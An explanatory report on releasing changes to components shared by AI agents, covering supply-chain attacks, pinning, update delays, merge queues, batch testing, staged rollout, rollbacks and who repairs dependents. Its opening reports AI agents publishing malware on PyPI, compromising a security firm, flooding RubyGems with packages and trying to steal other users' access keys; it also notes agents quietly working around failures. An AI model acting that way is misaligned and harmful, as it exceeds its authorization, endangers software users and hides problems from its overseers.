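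In November, OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) described two malicious releases of a package for building agents. Both releases came from the package's legitimate publisher, probably through a hijacked account. As with LiteLLM in March, the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the package.

In these cases, people attacked components that agents use, but in two others, agents were the publishers. *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude's PyPI Attack* (Gooding, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Mythos 5 had published malware on PyPI and compromised a security company. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026) identifies the package as mlflow-ui. Anthropic first disclosed the incident in July and attributed the model's behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness.

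The other case involved RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. On May 11 and 12, 2026, agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages, and RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributes the packages to agents at OpenAI, partly because hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names. Kitts and colleagues could see only the public packages, not the agents' reasoning. OpenAI was investigating the report in mid-September, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

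The RubyGems packages were new, so no existing program depended on them. Accounts of mlflow-ui also describe a package the model uploaded, not an update to one others already used. Both cases show that agents can publish harmful code without authorization, but neither shows an agent's update breaking something for existing users. The RubyGems agents came closer when they tried to steal other users' access keys, which might have let them change existing packages. It is not known whether they succeeded.

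### How far the comparison applies to agents

Like a developer who used Babel in 2016, the shop's forecasting agent relied on something it had never chosen. A project with a version range accepts new releases automatically, just as an agent that loads a shared guidance file receives whatever the file contains that day. In both settings, many users can depend on a few components, so it makes sense to check edits to those components most carefully.

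Most edits by agents are not attacks, however, so the exposure times above are a poor guide. Security researchers regularly scan PyPI for malware and have a direct way to report it, but nobody outside the furniture shop is checking whether list_orders still returns cancelled orders. An honest edit that causes no errors could go unnoticed for much longer than three hours, as LiteLLM's July update did. It may also be harder to decide what to do about it. Blocking malware helps nearly everyone, but undoing the edit to list_orders would bring back the mistaken invoices.

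Prompts have no generally accepted equivalent of semantic versioning. The convention's rule for minor releases would not carry over anyway, because additions can make agents do worse, as MCPEvol-Bench and the Claude Code length limit showed. A team could still number its prompt versions to help identify which one an agent had loaded. But a version number could indicate that an edit was safe only if somebody had tested the edit with the agents and models that use the prompt.

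Agents may also adapt where an ordinary program would stop. A current coding agent that couldn't install left-pad could easily write the 11 lines itself. But after Koçulu deleted his packages, strangers published new ones under several of the same names, so an agent that kept trying to install them might have run a stranger's code. Workarounds can also hide a problem from the people who could fix it. PyPI acted on the LiteLLM release after users reported it, and an agent that quietly switched to another package might not have reported anything.

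A company can find many of the agents that depend on a shared component and run those agents' tests before releasing a change, while the developer of a public package can't test most of the programs that use it. The two studies also covered packages written largely before coding agents were common. For both reasons, neither 11.7% nor 16.6% is a good estimate of how often an agent's edit will break another agent's work.

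## How should changes to shared components be released?

A company that runs both a shared component and the agents that use it can decide when each agent receives a new version. The furniture shop could pin the refund agent to one version of list_orders, make the agent wait before accepting newer versions, or update the agent at the same time as the function.

### Pinning, delays and simultaneous updates

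Pinning sets the exact version that a dependent uses. If the refund agent had pinned list_orders to the May version, it would still have received cancelled orders in June. But a pinned agent also misses corrections, and somebody eventually has to update the pin. If an agent jumps 20 releases at once and then does worse, any of the 20 could be responsible.

A pin also protects only what it specifies. Builds that ran Trivy by version label received malicious code after attackers moved those labels to it. A hash, a value computed from a file's contents, would not have matched the altered files. In the shop, a pinned list_orders would still read the live order database, so its results would change if another agent moved the cancelled orders to an archive.

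An update delay makes a dependent wait a set time before accepting a new version. The malicious LiteLLM and axios releases of March 2026 were each available for less than three hours, so a one-day delay would have kept both out. The same delay would have let through LiteLLM's July update, which raised costs for six days before a fix appeared.

Delays hold back good releases too. Suppose one release a year has a fault that would cost the shop $5,000, and other users find it within a day. Five other releases that year fix faults that each cost the shop $100 a day until it installs the fix. Waiting one day before installing each release then saves $5,000 a year and costs $500, while waiting two weeks saves no more and costs $7,000.

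A waiting period also depends on somebody else using the new version first. That is likely with a popular public package, but if all the shop's agents wait a week before using the new list_orders, they learn nothing about it during that week.

Simultaneous updates are easiest when all the code is in one repository, because a single commit can change list_orders and repair the refund agent. Google uses such a repository and treats the latest version on the main branch as the current one, so engineers don't have to work out which old versions are compatible. But someone must find and repair every dependent before merging, and a fault that the tests miss reaches all the dependents at once.

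Some teams combine these approaches. Meta (2025) describes teams that keep separate development and production versions of their code in different directories of one repository. They do this when testing is very expensive or a change could cause major disruption.

| Policy | What it prevents | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Unexpected new versions | Missed fixes and large later updates | Data or services behind the pinned version change |
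| Delayed updates | Faults that others find quickly | Later fixes | Nobody uses the new version during the delay |
| Updating all dependents at once | Incompatible versions in use together | Finding and repairing every dependent first | The dependency graph is incomplete, or the tests miss a fault |

For a function like list_orders, with a few known users inside one company, updating everything at once is usually best. Pins and short delays make more sense for outside packages, whose developers can't repair the shop's agents.

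### How a merge queue works

Updating dependents together doesn't help if two agents are preparing different updates at the same time. A merge queue puts finished pull requests in order and tests each one with everything ahead of it. Suppose that edits A, B and C are waiting:

1. The queue tests the main branch with A, with A and B, and with A, B and C. The three tests can run at the same time.
2. If all three pass, the queue merges the edits in order.
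3. If the test of A and B fails but A passes alone, the queue merges A and returns B to its author.
4. C's test included B, so the queue tests C again with only A ahead of it.

If A is the price cache described earlier and B is the bulk update, the queue is the first place they run together. It will still merge both unless one of the project's tests uses them together.

A queue can help a lot when such tests exist. At Uber, where human developers made the changes, the main branch passed its tests only 52% of the time before the company introduced a queue and more than 99% of the time afterward.

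Testing in parallel wastes work when edits fail. If each edit has a 95% chance of passing, the test result for the tenth edit in line is usable only if the nine ahead of it all pass, which happens 63% of the time (0.95⁹). For the twentieth, this drops to 38%.

The queue can also stop everyone's work at once. mabl (2026) reports that when its merge queue broke, the company lost a day at a time. A rising number of edits adds to the strain. PostHog's *10,000 PRs a month is easy* compares putting its testing system through 50% monthly growth in pull requests to "spraying a house fire with gasoline".

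### Testing combinations and batches

Testing every combination of waiting edits is impractical. Twenty edits form 1,048,555 groups of two or more, including 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. At one minute per test, testing every group would take about two years.

A queue needs only 20 tests because it merges the edits in a fixed order. The main branch will contain edit 1, then edits 1 and 2, and so on, but never edits 3 and 17 alone. If somebody later removes edit 5, the branch will contain a combination that the queue never tested. A revert therefore needs its own test, even though it only restores old code.

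Batch testing reduces the number of tests further by running several edits together once. If the batch passes, all of them merge. If it fails, one simple approach is to test each edit separately. With *k* edits in a batch and a chance *q* that any one is faulty, the average number of test runs per edit is

1/*k* + 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

The first term is each edit's share of the batch test, and the rest is the chance that the batch fails and the edit needs a separate test.

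| Edits per batch | Runs per edit if 1% are faulty | Runs per edit if 5% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Larger batches save work only when faults are rare. If 5% of edits are faulty, which is close to the rate Danjou reported for private projects, a batch of 20 fails 64% of the time, and each failure delays the good edits in the batch.

The formula assumes that a faulty edit also fails when tested alone. The price cache and the bulk update would each pass alone, so testing them separately would not explain why the batch failed. Adding the edits back in their original order would show where the batch starts to fail, and bisection can find that point in a batch of 20 in at most five runs. A batch can also pass because one edit hides a fault in another, which then appears when somebody changes the first edit.

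### Staged release

Some faults appear only in use. In a staged release, a few dependents receive the new version first, and the rest follow if nothing goes wrong. If a fault causes a visible error in 1% of runs, the first group needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of at least one error.

A silent change could pass through every stage without an error. To catch the edit to list_orders, the shop could run the old and new versions on June's orders and compare the results before the refund agent acts on either. The old version would return 20 cancelled orders and the new one would return none. Someone would still have to decide whether the difference was intended.

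Staging also means two versions run side by side for a while. In Kim and Kang's simulated rollout, this let calls written for one version of GitHub's server reach the other and request public repositories.

The software-monitoring company Honeycomb limits the harm from bad changes mainly by reverting them quickly. Honeycomb's *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices* describes a typical workday with 12 to 14 deployments containing about 70 pull requests in total, one to three of which engineers later revert. Another deployment follows within the hour, so a bad change doesn't last long, but it reaches everyone before engineers revert it.

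Honeycomb also uses feature flags, settings that turn a single change on or off without a new deployment. Engineers can use a flag to limit a change to a few users, or to disable it without undoing the other changes released with it. However, 20 independent flags allow more than a million combinations, so a team that never removes old flags recreates the testing problem that the queue avoided.

### What a rollback leaves behind

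A rollback restores an earlier version of a component, but not the state of everything that used the newer one. Suppose the shop discovers the fault in list_orders in July and restores the old function:

| Situation in July | Does restoring the function correct it? | What else the shop must do |
|---|---|---|
| list_orders leaves out cancelled orders | Yes | Nothing |
| The June report says no refunds are due | No | Run the refund agent again |
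| The refund reserve is zero | No | Run the forecasting agent on the new report |
| The shop has spent the cash | No | Borrow money for the refunds |
| Customers have disputed their payments | No | Pay them and settle the disputes |

The order of these repairs matters because the forecasting agent will set the reserve to zero again if it runs before the refund agent has corrected its report. Rerunning an agent can also do new harm. If an employee has already refunded some customers by hand, the refund agent could pay them again unless it checks a record of each deposit.

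Restored code may also misread data that the newer version wrote. Suppose the new list_orders stored deposits in cents. The old version would read 5,000 cents as $5,000 instead of $50. Until the shop is sure it won't need to roll back, the new version should write data that the old one can read.

Restoring list_orders does not correct what agents saved while it was faulty. The refund agent might have stored "June had no cancellations" in its memory, or written a skill that works around the shorter list. If the shop records what each agent read and wrote, as PROV-AGENT does, it can search for everything that relied on the faulty version.

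Rolling back code can't undo a payment or unsend an email. For these actions, the shop could release the new code but delay its effects. For instance, the refund agent could prepare its decisions, and the shop could hold the payments until those decisions have been compared with the old version's. This delays every refund a little, but allows mistakes to be found before they reach a customer.

### What high-volume teams found

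At high volume, testing and merging can become the slowest part of the work. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure seems closer to a peak than an average. Willison (2026), a developer, describes the chart in Anthropic's article, *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, as showing about 17,000 a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on September 9.

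At that peak, a change merged every three seconds. If each round of tests took 15 minutes, a queue that tested one change at a time could handle only 96 changes a day, and more than 300 would arrive during each round.

Anthropic replaced Git with its own version control system, Scion, and moved its main repository to it within five months. It also built a code review system called Antique and new ways to merge large numbers of reviewed changes. Automated testing alone required about 25 million copies of the code a day, or roughly 800 for every change merged on the busiest day. Scion moves repository operations to a central server, which reduces the data on each machine but means developers can't work independently offline, according to InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026). Google also built its own central system and likewise considers centralization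 critical at its size.

Claude is by far the heaviest user of Scion, according to one of its engineers. Anthropic's figures therefore show the amount of shared code that agents can now change, but not how often one agent's change broke another's work.

Honeycomb has published figures on failures as well. According to Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. By June, AI had contributed to at least 82.6% of new lines of code. Incidents rose too:

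| Period | Incidents per quarter | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 average | 18.5 | 1.0 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | 32 | 1.7 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 53 | 2.9 times |

Honeycomb concludes that incidents have grown roughly in proportion to the number of changes, which was about 2.5 times its earlier level. That fits the two quarters combined, but it doesn't explain why incidents increased by two-thirds from the first quarter to the second, when the company says merges stayed roughly flat after allowing for unusual weeks. If incidents occurred independently at a constant rate, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Faults from earlier changes may have taken time to surface, or the changes may have become riskier.

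The company reports no spectacular failure caused by AI, such as a deleted database, which it credits to safeguards such as limited access and separation between components. It also hired engineers and reorganized its work during this period, and it doesn't separately report incidents in which one agent's edit affected another. The figures are therefore evidence about faster change in general.

Teams can release changes faster without causing more disruption. Honeycomb cites figures from Intercom, a customer-service software company, where downtime from breaking code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code, compared with 5.39% of those written by people. Honeycomb warns that people may have made the harder changes, so the gap doesn't show that agents are ten times as reliable.

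By April, AI was approving 19.2% of Intercom's pull requests, while a person still approved every one at Honeycomb. Honeycomb's goals for the year are to merge at least 25% of pull requests without human review and to keep the share of changes that cause failures below 3%. At 70 changes a day, a 3% failure rate would still mean about two failures a day.

### The changes to Basecamp 5

None of these methods would necessarily catch changes that work but make the program harder to maintain. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DHH*, an interview from August 2026, David Heinemeier Hansson describes such a case at his company, 37signals. In February, designers there were allowed to use agents to write features for Basecamp 5, the company's project management software. He says each of the resulting pull requests could perhaps have been justified for a moment, but together they "destroyed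 the architecture of the system". Programmers cleaned it up by hand.

Suppose three agents each add their own way of sending notifications, and all three work. A merge queue would probably pass these changes, since it checks whether the tests still succeed. But a later agent then has three patterns to copy, and a correction to one leaves the other two unchanged. Somebody has to review the combined result, for example by looking at a week's changes to one part of the program together.

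This is direct evidence that agents' edits can damage a shared design, although people chose the features and Heinemeier Hansson gives no measurements. He also says things are "quite different now" with newer models. Better models may write more consistent changes, but an agent that sees only its own task can still duplicate what another agent is writing at the same time.

### Who repairs the dependents?

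*Software Engineering at Google* divides responsibility for breakage between the team that changes shared infrastructure and the teams that use it. Under the Churn Rule, the team making the change must either move internal users to the new version itself or make the change without breaking their code. Under the Beyoncé Rule, a team whose product breaks can't blame the infrastructure change if no automated test revealed the problem. The book summarizes this second rule as "If you liked it, you should have put a CI test on it," where CI stands for continuous integration.

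The Churn Rule saves work because the editing team already understands the change. Suppose 30 teams each need three hours to understand it and half an hour to repair their code. Together they would spend 105 hours, while the editing team would spend 15 if it could make each repair as quickly. The rule also makes the editing team bear part of the harm its change does to others, which gives it a reason to choose a less disruptive design.

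Under the Churn Rule, the billing agent would have to get the invoices right and also give the refund agent another source of cancelled orders. Alternatively, the billing agent could move its new condition into its own code, which is much easier. The billing agent needs a dependency graph to find the affected agents and permission to propose edits to them. If it misunderstands the refund agent's job, it could break that agent while trying to repair it, so the refund agent's tests should stay outside the billing agent's control.

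Under the Beyoncé Rule, the refund agent, or the person responsible for it, would have to supply a contract test that looks for a cancelled order. This gives the billing agent a clear limit on what it must check. But the rule is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary code, because an agent may not be able to identify what it relies on and its results vary between runs. Detecting a small fall in its success rate can take more than a thousand runs per version, which is too many for every edit. The shop could require quick tests for every edit and run the long comparison between versions only for major changes to prompts or models.

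If neither side had a test, the Beyoncé Rule would make the refund agent's owner responsible for the repair, but customers would still receive their deposits late. Each shared component and each dependent agent should have a person responsible for it, since an agent whose task has ended can't be held accountable for a failure that appears a month later.

Repairs can also spread new problems. When a fault gets past both the person directing an agent and the reviewer, Honeycomb adds a rule to its guidance file, a skill or the instructions of a reviewing agent. The rule can prevent the same mistake in many later tasks. But it is also an edit to a shared component, so it needs the same tests and staged release as the change that caused the fault.
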